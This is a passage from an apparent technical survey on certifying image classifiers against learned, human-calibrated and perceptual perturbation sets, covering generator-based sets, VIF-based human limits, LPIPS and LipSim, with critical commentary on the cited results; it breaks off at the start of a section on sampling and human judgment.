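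They collect pairs, each consisting of an image x and a changed version x̃ of it, and train a neural network called a generator to produce the second from the first. The generator g (the letter stood for a smoothed classifier earlier) also takes a list of numbers z, the latent code, which determines the change it makes. One code might dim the light and another might move it to the left. The learned perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a certain size:

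S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This set has the same form as the set of all rotations of an image, with the code in place of the angle and a network in place of the formula. The network's weights are fixed after training, so a computer can work with the set. GSmooth, described earlier, also trained a network to imitate a transformation, but it imitated blurs that software could already produce. Here the network can learn from the pairs alone, without anyone needing to know how the change came about.

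### What the proof leaves open

A certificate for a learned set is a proof that

h(g(z, x)) = h(x) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

This result is only about the two networks. To draw conclusions about real changes in lighting, we also need coverage, which means that for every real changed version x̃, the set must contain an image close enough to x̃ that h gives both the same label. The generator must also preserve the class, so that O(g(z, x)) = O(x) for every code z in the ball, where O is the labelling oracle. If it doesn't, the set is too wide, and a certificate for the correct label of x guarantees that h mislabels some images in the set.

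For every guarantee of this kind, the verifier proves only that the label stays constant over the generated images. A certified classifier that labels x correctly also labels real changed versions of x correctly if the generator covers those changes and preserves the class.

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. A set has the "necessary subset" property for a pair (x, x̃), with error at most δ, if it contains some image x′ with

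d(x′, x̃) < δ,

where d is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixels. The "sufficient likelihood" property treats the code as random, which turns the generator into a probability distribution over changed images. It requires this distribution to give the real changed version at least a certain likelihood. A generator with this property is useful for making extra training images, because random codes will often produce realistic changes.

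Both properties test whether the set covers real changes, and neither requires a generated image to keep its class. The set of all possible images satisfies the first property with zero error for every pair. The second property penalizes sets that are too wide, but only on average. If one code in a hundred turned a cat into a dog, the likelihood of the real changes would fall by only about 1%, yet a certificate would have to hold for that code too.

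### How the generator learns

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. The encoder sees both x and x̃ and outputs a range of codes that could describe the change, as a mean and a spread. The prior network sees only x and outputs the mean and spread of the codes to expect for that image. The decoder is the generator g. During training, the decoder receives a random code from the encoder's range and tries to rebuild x̃. The training maximizes

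average of log p(x̃ | z, x) − KL(encoder's distribution, prior's distribution).

The first term is large when the rebuilt image is accurate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 if they are the same. Without this penalty, the encoder could place the codes for real changes anywhere, and nobody would know which codes to certify. The penalty pulls the codes towards the prior's mean, so the perturbation set can be a ball around that mean, with distances measured in units of the prior's spread.

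Two theorems connect this training to the two properties. For the first, suppose the squared error of the rebuilt image is 0.01 on average over the encoder's random codes, and take a ball that contains half of those codes. Some code in the ball must have an error of at most 0.02, because if they all had more, that half alone would push the average above 0.01. The second step limits how far this code can be from the prior's mean. A small divergence keeps the two distributions close together, so the code lies within

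ε = B · r + √(K₁ + K₂ + …),

where r is the radius of the ball, each Kᵢ bounds twice the divergence for one number in the code, and B is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the Kᵢ. A generator that does well on the training objective for a pair therefore has the necessary subset property for that pair.

The second theorem bounds the average error over random codes near the prior's mean, which gives the sufficient likelihood property. This bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the Kᵢ. Wong and Kolter consider the gap partly desirable, because a set whose average image had to be close to one particular changed version could contain little variety.

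If an image has several changed versions, the divergence and the error can't both go to 0, as they do in the theoretical limit of perfect training. With a divergence of 0, the encoder's output no longer depends on the changed image x̃, so the decoder has no information about which version to rebuild. The theorem's radius can also be larger than the one used in practice. For CIFAR-10, the average divergence was 69.3 and the code had about 500 numbers. For a pair with that divergence and a ball containing half the codes, the theorem would require a radius of at least 22 + 12 = 34, but the experiments used a radius of 28.

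Wong and Kolter set that radius by encoding a held-out collection of pairs and choosing the smallest ball that contained all the mean codes. They therefore measured coverage on examples, and the theorems explain why training tends to produce it.

The training objective doesn't limit how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero for almost every code but has a narrow spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the error peaks at 100 but averages about 0.004 over normally distributed codes. Random samples would land on the spike less than once in 10,000 draws, but a verifier has to consider every code on it.

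Requiring every generated image to be close to the real transformed image doesn't work either, because a digit rotated 45° left and the same digit rotated 45° right are both acceptable but have very different pixels.

### Twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10

For their main experiment, Wong and Kolter applied each of 12 standard corruptions, at the highest severity, to all the CIFAR-10 images, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. The corruptions were four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), three kinds of weather (snow, frost and fog), and five digital changes (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). They kept three other corruptions out of training to test how well the results carried over.

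They trained classifiers in several ways and attacked each one by searching the codes for an image it would misclassify. The codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of real corrupted images lie within radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training images | The 12 corruptions | The 3 unseen corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
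| Ordinary images | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random generated images | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst generated images (adversarial training) | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At radius 3.9, adversarial training with the generator reached 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for training on the corrupted images themselves. Training on randomly generated images produced most of that gain. The comparison also favours the last two rows, because the attacks use the same generator that produced the training images. This problem doesn't affect the first two columns, where the improvement over training on the corrupted images was 2.6 points on the 12 known corruptions and 4.9 points on the unseen ones.

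The generator placed some corruptions closer to the centre than others, so a radius that contains half of all the codes doesn't contain half of each corruption's codes. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. Robustness at a radius of 3.9 is therefore mostly robustness to certain kinds of corruption, which makes this radius easier to interpret than one in pixel space.

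The set doesn't reproduce the real corruptions exactly, and the closest generated image had a mean squared error of about 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a Euclidean distance of about √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 4. A classifier could give the same answer on all the generated images and still change it somewhere between the closest one and the real corrupted image. Making the classifier robust to pixel changes of that size around every generated image would fix this, but the pixel-noise certificates described earlier reach a distance of only 1.6 with noise of 0.5 and 10,000 samples.

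### Smoothing over codes

Wong and Kolter obtain certificates by adding Gaussian noise to the code instead of the pixels. The base classifier labels 10,000 images g(z, x), each with a random code z. The usual smoothing formula then converts the share of the most common label into a certified radius, with a 0.1% chance of error for each input x.

| Noise in the code | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
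|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

One of the figures for noise of 3.19 looks doubtful. The certified accuracy at radius 2.7 equals the accuracy on unaltered images, which would mean that every correctly labelled image was certified at that radius. Yet more than half of these certificates are lost at radius 3.9, although the share of votes required rises only from about 80% to 89%.

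No image had a certificate at radius 10.2. Reaching that radius with noise of 3.19 requires all 10,000 votes to agree. Wong and Kolter also suspect that the noise moves the codes too far from the centre, into regions where the generator was trained on few real corruptions. They estimate the noise's typical length at about 23, but for a code of 500 numbers it should be closer to 3.19 × √500 ≈ 71. That is far beyond the perturbation set's radius of 28, so most of the base classifier's votes would be on images from outside the set.

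The certification procedure also starts from the original image x and varies only the code. In use, a classifier would receive a changed image g(z₀, x) without knowing x or z₀. If it then applied its own random changes, the base classifier would receive g(z, g(z₀, x)), an image that has passed through the generator twice. The smoothing proof requires this to equal g(z₀ + z, x), which the training doesn't ensure. Rotation fails for the same reason, and GSmooth needed a second source of noise to allow for the mismatch. Without such a correction, the certified figures apply only to a system that has access to the original image and the code.

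### Changing the light

The second experiment used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. None of these conditions counts as the unaltered one, so Wong and Kolter trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The classifier had to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper.

Under attacks over the full radius of 17, accuracy was 35.4% after adversarial training with the generator and 27.1% after training on the real photographs. Under real lighting changes that were not chosen to cause errors, training on the photographs did better, with 45.2% accuracy against 41.7%. Smoothing over codes certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which contains half of the lighting codes. The smoothed classifier labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes. These certificates are weak and have the same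 problem with the original image, but they cover a kind of change that formula-based methods cannot certify.

At the full radius, the generated images begin to have dark shadows that hide the objects. A person can't tell fabric from plastic in a black area either, so these images no longer have their original labels. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their way of choosing the radius can introduce unwanted changes, but argue that a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, which may leave out real attacks. That is reasonable when the set is used to test for attacks, because a person can discard the bad images. But a certificate requires the classifier to give the same answer across the whole set, including on images with black areas.

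### Generator and classifier as one network

A deterministic verifier can avoid the double pass through the generator. It attaches the generator to the front of the classifier and treats the two as a single network,

H(z) = h(g(z, x)),

with x fixed and the code as the only input. The classifier then receives each changed image exactly as it would in use, and the verifier bounds the margin over all codes in a ball or box. Most generators consist of the same kinds of layers as classifiers, so existing verifiers can often handle the combination.

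Treating the two networks together gives tighter bounds than setting separate limits for each pixel, which would ignore that all the pixels depend on the same code. DeepG uses lines instead of a box for the same reason.

The difficulty grows sharply with the length of the code. Cutting the range of each number in half gives 32 pieces for a code of 5 numbers and 2⁵⁰⁰ for a code of 500. The generator's layers also loosen the bounds before they reach the classifier. Diffusion models, which make many of today's realistic pictures, would be especially hard for a verifier to handle because they run a large network repeatedly to make one image, and the bounds would have to pass through every run.

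Generators also tend to contain functions that verifiers handle badly. Many end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. A chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), based on joint work with Haoze Wu and others, covers certifying networks against real-world shifts. It handles S-shaped functions by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in which the verifier starts with rough bounds and tightens them only where they produce false counterexamples.

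In an invented example, a pixel has the value p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for t between −2 and 2, and the margin is 0.75 + 0.2t − p. The verifier first allows any p between 0.12 and 0.88 and finds an apparent failure at t = −2 and p = 0.88, where the margin is −0.53. But the actual pixel value at t = −2 is 0.12, which gives a margin of 0.23, so the failure comes from the rough bounds. The verifier then splits the range at t = 0 and encloses the curve with straight lines on each side. These tighter bounds prove that the margin is at least 0.21 everywhere.

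Robey measures the method by how large a radius the solver can verify and how long it takes, with experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Sets without an original image

A generator doesn't have to start from a particular picture. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verify networks that steer a simulated car, using a decoder that generates the whole road image from a code of eight numbers. The set they certify is meant to contain road images in general that call for a certain action, rather than altered copies of one image. This is closer to the human-defined set than anything described so far in this section.

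Their method, SEVIN, starts with greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels from a driving simulator, each labelled with a steering action. An encoder converts each image into a code. For each action, such as a right turn, the researchers collect the codes of the matching images and compute the smallest convex region containing a sample of them. A verifier called α,β-CROWN then analyses the decoder and the steering network together and tries to prove that the car steers right for every code in the right-turn region.

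Parameshwaran and Wang checked two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, against five properties. Two required the car to steer in the correct direction, and three required the steering value to stay within a certain range. On unaltered images, the verifier proved all five for both networks in less than a second each. For brightness and motion blur, they added altered images to the data, trained new autoencoders and built new regions.

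| Change | Strength | NvidiaNet, properties proved | ResNet18, properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness | 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness | 50–150% | not reported | 3 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Motion blur | 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 of 5 |

At the strongest brightness changes, ResNet18 failed two properties, one of which required it never to steer left in the region for right turns.

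The short code made these proofs faster. Under brightness changes, SEVIN took roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on the two properties about direction, while the verifier took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds when it worked directly on the 5,120 pixels. But the two approaches cover different sets of images, so these times compare only the speed of the proofs.

The proofs depend on the claim that every code in a region decodes to a picture for which the region's action is correct. Parameshwaran and Wang present this as a lemma, arguing that every code in the region is a mixture of codes with the correct action and that the decoder is continuous. But continuity only means that the picture changes gradually between two codes. Between the codes for two right turns, the picture could gradually become a straight road and then a right turn again. The claim is therefore an assumption about the labelling oracle, and it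 is another form of the class-preservation condition.

They also assume that replacing a real image with its decoded version barely changes the steering, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. This difference can be measured on the images in the collection, but a new image may decode less accurately. The paper describes the actions as recordings from the simulator's autopilot, but its formula for the regions sorts images by the steering network's own output. If the regions follow that formula, a proof shows that the network is consistent between the sampled images, but the network could still steer the wrong way on all of them.

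In some cases, part of the generator's input code has a known meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of problems in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a taxiway. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings, and produces a picture for a steering network. The verifier has to show that the network's steering stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. Because the position and heading are inputs, one can calculate how the aircraft should steer without asking a person to label the picture. It is still uncertain whether the picture matches the aircraft's given position.

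Another set of problems in the competition tests a generator on this point. The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, which is trained to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. It receives a distance and four random numbers and generates the view from a car with another vehicle that distance ahead. The discriminator estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier joins the two networks and must prove that, if the requested distance and the random numbers stay within small ranges, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range.

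The 2026 competition included eight such cGAN networks, some of them vision transformers, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The 21 problems had a total time limit of six hours. The pictures measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Because the networks have only five inputs, tools that split the input range can feasibly handle even networks this large. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that SEVIN uses, came first overall across the regular problem sets.

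Until recently, researchers had to combine networks manually before entering them in this competition, because its format for specifying properties allowed only one network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the format, released in 2026, allows a single property to refer to several networks. This makes conditions that involve a generator easier to specify, but it doesn't make the generator more faithful.

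### When a counterexample is the generator's fault

If the proof fails, a verifier may return a code for which the combined network gives the wrong answer. Running the network on that code shows whether its output breaks the property being checked. In the 2026 competition, the organizers did this for every submitted counterexample and confirmed a violation only if the output broke the property with no allowance for rounding. This check rules out false alarms like the one in the sigmoid example, but it doesn't determine which of the two networks caused the error.

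Someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the classifier or the generator failed. If the picture still clearly shows a cat and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier is wrong. If the generator has covered the cat with a black shadow or turned it into a dog, the generator is at fault and the classifier may have behaved well. In the cGAN problems, a violation can mean that the generator placed the vehicle at the wrong distance or that the discriminator gave the wrong output for a correct image. When ResNet18 steered left in the region for right turns, it may have failed on a very bright road, or the decoder may have produced a road that no longer turned right.

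A successful proof is harder to question because it doesn't come with an image to inspect. If the generator makes some images that no longer belong to their original class and the classifier still gives them the original label, the verifier reports success. It also reports success if the generator ignores its code and always returns the original image, though a coverage test on real pairs would catch that. Inspecting random samples helps with the first problem only if the codes that produce such images are common.

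A faulty image is hard to remove even after it has been found. Reducing the radius excludes it, but also excludes real changes whose codes are equally far from the centre. In the lighting experiment, reducing the radius from 17 to 7.35 excludes half of the lighting codes. Researchers could instead cut out a region of codes around the faulty image, but they would have to know where the region ends, which again requires people to judge the images in it.

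Adversarial training can worsen this problem. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter searched the whole ball of radius 28 for difficult images and trained the classifier to give each one its original label. If some of those images no longer showed their original class, the classifier was learning to ignore changes that people would notice, as the MNIST networks did when they kept their answers on relabelled digits. Wong and Kolter describe the difficult images they show as reasonable corruptions, but they did not test this with human judges.

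## Ranges and distances fitted to human judgments

Human judgments can also set the boundary of a perturbation set directly. Researchers show people images with increasingly strong changes, find the point at which recognition starts to suffer, and expect a model to handle everything up to that point. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change to an image not affect a machine vision model's decisions if it doesn't affect people's.

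### Measuring how much people tolerate

A limit on the parameter itself would not work well, because the same brightness shift can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. Hu and colleagues therefore use a measure based on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the changed image. They define the visual change as

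Δv = 1 − VIF.

Δv is 0 if VIF is above 1, which means that the change improved the picture, or if a second formula predicts that people can't see the change. A Δv of 1 means that no visual information is left.

Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 people whether images shown for a fifth of a second contained a car. For each of eight transformations, they used 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet photographs. Five people labelled each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

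To find the limits, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the Δv at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They found a separate limit for consistency, the point at which people more often gave the changed image a different answer from the original.

| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
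|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift of the colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

People could still recognize cars at a defocus blur of 0.98, where only 2% of the information survives as measured by VIF. But they only had to decide between "car" and "not a car", and telling apart a thousand classes would take more detail. The limits also depend on the images. The accuracy limit for frost was 0.61 on CIFAR-10's small images, instead of 0.84.

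Hu and colleagues argue that the limits apply to new photographs from the same collection, because two random samples, each containing 60% of the images, produced much the same curves as the full set. This is weak evidence, since the samples overlap and the full set contains both.

### The two requirements and how to test them

The first requirement, correctness preservation, compares the model's accuracy on changed and original images:

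accuracy on changed images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on original images,

where t_c is the human limit for accuracy. The second, prediction preservation, compares how often the model keeps its label:

share of labels kept when Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share of labels kept when Δv ≤ ε,

where t_p is the human limit for consistency and ε is so small that the images have barely changed. Without this baseline, the model would have to keep every single label. Prediction preservation doesn't require true labels, so engineers can check it on images that nobody has labelled.

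To test a model, Hu and colleagues draw random photographs and random parameter values within the human limit. They estimate the gap between the two sides of the requirement, together with its standard deviation σ, and the model passes if

estimated gap + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

For example, Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, from 99.53% to 99.08%. The drop is 0.45 percentage points and σ is 0.61, so the left side is about 1.45 and the model fails.

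All 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested failed. But failing doesn't prove that a model is worse than people, because a model exactly as accurate on changed images as on originals would fail 95% of the time. ResNet50's gap, for example, is small enough to be due to chance. Some gaps on CIFAR-10 were much larger. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

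The second requirement also revealed a weakness that was not visible from accuracy alone. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 network ranked second of seven for preserving its accuracy but last for keeping its predicted labels unchanged.

Both requirements concern averages, so a model can meet them and still fail on a few photographs, or at a few brightness values for every photograph.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), Shen, Hu and colleagues extended the human data to 14 transformations, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. They state that they measure average performance, and they averaged accuracy over the full range of Δv, from 0 to 1. None of their 21 networks matched people across the full range of Gaussian noise, although the best three did better than people above a Δv of 0.85. The largest gaps between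 networks and people were for blur.

Newer models have caught up with people on some tests. In *LAION-C* (2025), which used a different set of strong distortions, the best models matched or outperformed the human observers. It is therefore becoming realistic to require that models at least match people on average, but these results don't show how the models would do against the worst change in a range.

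Shen and colleagues also found a way to run fewer human experiments. People's accuracy fell in nearly the same way across four kinds of noise, and likewise across five kinds of blur, so researchers could measure one kind from each group and reuse the result for the others.

### From a human limit to a certified range

Hu and colleagues test models against their limits and don't certify them, but a limit on Δv can also supply the range for a certificate. Lowering the contrast is the easiest case to work through. If an image's detail is equally strong everywhere, VIF simplifies to

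VIF = ln(1 + c²s) / ln(1 + s),

where c is the factor by which the contrast falls and s is the strength of the detail relative to the noise that the formula assumes in human vision.

Take an image with s = 100. The human limit for contrast is Δv ≤ 0.77, so VIF must be at least 0.23. This gives

1 + 100c² ≥ 101^0.23 ≈ 2.89,

and therefore c ≥ 0.137. By this measure, people tolerate a drop in contrast to about 14% of the original.

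*TSS* writes c as eᵏ, so the certificate has to cover every k from −1.98 to 0. A classifier smoothed over k with Gaussian noise of σ = 1 achieves this if Φ⁻¹(p_A) is above 1.98, that is, if the base classifier is right on more than 97.6% of the random draws.

A flatter image with s = 10 reaches the same limit at 27% contrast, or k = −1.30, and needs only about 90.4%, so the verifier must compute the range separately for each image. Both ranges are far wider than the one for which *TSS* reported certificates on ImageNet, where the lowest contrast was 60%, or k = −0.51.

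This calculation works because VIF falls steadily as the contrast falls, so every contrast above the computed limit also satisfies the human limit. VIF may not fall steadily under other transformations, and the verifier would then have to bound Δv between the tested parameter values, just as it has to bound the image between tested angles.

The method doesn't extend to rotation, because VIF isn't suited to geometric changes, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) includes human responses to rotation, translation and scaling, with 105 observers and more than 20,000 comparisons. But the observers judged how different the images looked, not whether the class had changed.

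### Why an average doesn't protect a particular image

A human limit shows that recognition holds up on average, but a certificate applies to a single image. For example, if people are normally right 95% of the time and an interval just below the limit contains 250 answers, their accuracy there could fall to 93% without the drop being statistically significant.

In a test with two choices, people are still right half the time if they guess when they can't recognize anything. A fall in their accuracy from 95% to 93% could then mean that about 4% of the images had become unrecognizable. A certificate for one of those images would guarantee that the classifier keeps its label even though people no longer see the object.

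Asking people about the particular image at the end of its own range would be safer. If 20 out of 20 people recognize the cat at 14% contrast, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of similar viewers would. If we also assume that raising the contrast never makes the cat harder to recognize, this one test covers the whole range.

For a test set of 500 images, this would take 10,000 answers, twice as many as Hu and colleagues collected on changed images for each transformation. It wouldn't help with new images that arrive while the system is in use. With several parameters, people would have to judge many more combinations.

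### A distance learned from how images look

Researchers can also use human data to choose a better distance than the pixel norms. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which compares how an image-recognition network processes two images.

The calculation starts by running both images through the same fixed network. At each layer, the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. LPIPS scales every list to length 1 and divides it by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. It then joins all the lists into one long list F(x), and the distance is

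d(x, x′) = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖.

The original LPIPS also weights the numbers to fit human judgments of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights because LPIPS follows human judgment well without them. Their perturbation set, which they call the neural perceptual threat model, contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

They intend this set to approximate the changes that people can't see. It is therefore meant to be much smaller than the human-defined set.

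To test the LPIPS distance, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an image and an attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated closely with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). Because the correlation is between averages over many images, the distance could still mislead for a single pair. Participants also did not say what the images showed, so the study did not measure whether an attack changed how people would label an image.

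Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on the most damaging images they could find inside the LPIPS ball. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best of these networks classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five other attacks tested, compared with 12.3% for training against Euclidean pixel changes. The five attacks included small displacements, recolouring and JPEG-like changes, none of which appeared in the LPIPS training. The same network classified 72.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

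The networks did much worse on the LPIPS ball, the set of changes they were trained for. The strongest attack within it reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4%, so no verifier could certify that network on more than 2.4% of the images for a ball of that size.

### Certifying a classifier over a perceptual ball

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, avoid this problem by building the classifier from the same distance that defines the set. Their classifier stores learned examples of each class, called prototypes, and assigns a new image the class of the nearest one. As far as they know, their certificates are the first for LPIPS balls.

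The proof only needs the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose an image is at distance 0.6 from the nearest cat prototype and 1.0 from the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves the image by r, its distance to the cat prototype can grow to at most 0.6 + r, and the other distances can't fall below 1.0 − r. The answer stays "cat" as long as r is less than 0.2. In general, the certified radius is

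(distance to the nearest wrong prototype − distance to the nearest right prototype) / 2.

The verifier doesn't have to propagate bounds through the LPIPS network, because the set and the classifier both depend only on distances. On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein report a higher certified accuracy than the accuracy Laidlaw and colleagues had measured under attack. However, the strongest attack had left an accuracy of at most 9.8%, which is a low figure to exceed.

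The classifier in the proof of Lemma 4 works the same way, using one example per class and a distance aligned with the labelling oracle.

### LipSim: a distance with provable stability

A perceptual distance relies on a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it too. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on DreamSim, then the leading perceptual distance. DreamSim combines the outputs of three large image networks, and its developers fitted it to human judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a reference.

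Ghazanfari and colleagues changed only the reference picture and measured how often each distance still agreed with the human answer. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Euclidean size of the pixel change | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

LipSim is more robust because its network has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the pixels change by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the network's output F(x) can't move by more than 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues built the network from layers that each have this property, so the whole network has it too. They first trained the network to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet photographs and then fitted it to the human answers.

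LipSim scales each output to length 1 and defines the distance as

d(x, x′) = 1 − F(x) · F(x′),

where the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a change δ to x, the distance moves by

|(F(x + δ) − F(x)) · F(x′)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

because the first factor has length at most ‖δ‖ and the second has length 1.

The same argument certifies LipSim's choice of which of two pictures, x₀ or x₁, is closer to the reference x. Suppose LipSim puts them at distances of 0.30 and 0.10 from x, so x₁ is closer by a margin of 0.20. This margin equals F(x) · (F(x₁) − F(x₀)), so a change to x of size ‖δ‖ can reduce it by at most ‖δ‖ times the length of F(x₁) − F(x₀). If that length is 0.5, the choice is certified up to a pixel distance of 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4.

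The version of LipSim in the table makes choices that both agree with people and have a certificate 62.9% of the time at a pixel distance of 0.14, 35.4% at 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Another version, trained for larger margins, reached 23.5% at 0.42. LipSim appears to be far more stable than can be proved, since the first version still agreed with people 82.9% of the time under attacks of size 0.5. But even 3.0 is a small distance for a photograph, far less than a slight change in brightness produces.

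These certificates cover the distance and the choices based on it, under small pixel changes to the reference picture. They don't certify an image classifier or show that the distance agrees with human judgment. If LipSim's network returned the same output for every image, for example, its distance would be perfectly stable but couldn't distinguish any two images.

Other work certifies similar properties by random smoothing. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proves that a model's output changes only slightly, as measured by a chosen distance such as perceptual similarity, when the input changes within a norm ball. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies perceptual hashes, short codes that software compares to find copies of a known picture. When the system matches a submitted picture to a known one, the method proves that changing the submitted picture's pixels within a certain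 Euclidean distance cannot break the match.

LipSim could also be combined with the prototype classifier of Voráček and Hein. The distance would have to be ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖, because LipSim's own distance violates the triangle inequality. A certified radius of 0.2 would then cover every image within 0.2 of the original in this perceptual distance, including every image within a Euclidean pixel distance of 0.2.

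### Whether attacks on the distance defeat its purpose

A certificate over a perceptual ball covers exactly the images that a fixed distance formula places in the ball, so an attack on the distance can't disprove the certificate. The attack shows that the ball doesn't match human judgment. The ball may leave out images that look the same as the original, or include images that people would put in another class.

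Ghazanfari and colleagues give examples of the first error. They altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, yet the DreamSim distance from each original to its altered copy was as large as the distance to a picture of something else. A DreamSim ball large enough to contain the copy would also contain the other picture. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same misalignment for pixel norms.

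LipSim's Lipschitz bound rules out this error for small changes. Because LipSim's outputs have length 1, the bound implies that its distance between x and x + δ is at most ‖δ‖²/2. A ball of LipSim radius 0.125 therefore includes every pixel change of size up to 0.5.

The second error is more serious for a certificate, because it makes the classifier provably wrong on some images. The Lipschitz bound helps only near pictures that people have already compared. If a dog photograph is at distance 0.5 from a cat photograph, a pixel change of size 0.3 can't bring it closer than 0.2. But another dog photograph could already be at distance 0.05 from the cat photograph, and the bound doesn't prevent this. By Lemma 4, a distance that ruled out both errors for the entire human-defined set would solve the classification problem.

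Perceptual distances also differ from human judgment even without an attack. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several of them, including LPIPS, with human thresholds for noticing geometric and colour changes, and concluded that none matches human behaviour. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that training image networks against small pixel changes brings their distances closer to human judgment and makes them more robust to attacks. It tests this robustness by running attacks and doesn't prove it.

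*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) states that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to attack, and proposes a measure that depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. The statement is too broad, because LipSim has been proven stable, though only for small changes.

These weaknesses matter more for some uses than for others. They directly threaten software that searches for copies of a picture, because an invisible change could hide a copy. Despite them, training with LPIPS improved the network's robustness to attacks not used in training.

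A perceptual ball used for a certificate only needs to be small enough that no image inside it has changed class. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this safe radius may differ from one image to the next. Their experiment relates average distances to how often people notice a change, so it can't establish the safe radius for a particular photograph.

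## Guarantees that do without a description of the set

Nobody has proved that a rotation range, a learned generator's images or a perceptual ball stays within the set of changes people would allow. The alternative is to leave that set undescribed and have people judge individual images. Researchers have tried sampling, learning from an attacker's successes and letting the classifier decline to answer, and they have proposed an open contest. Each approach gives up part of what a certificate provides.

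### Sampling images and asking people

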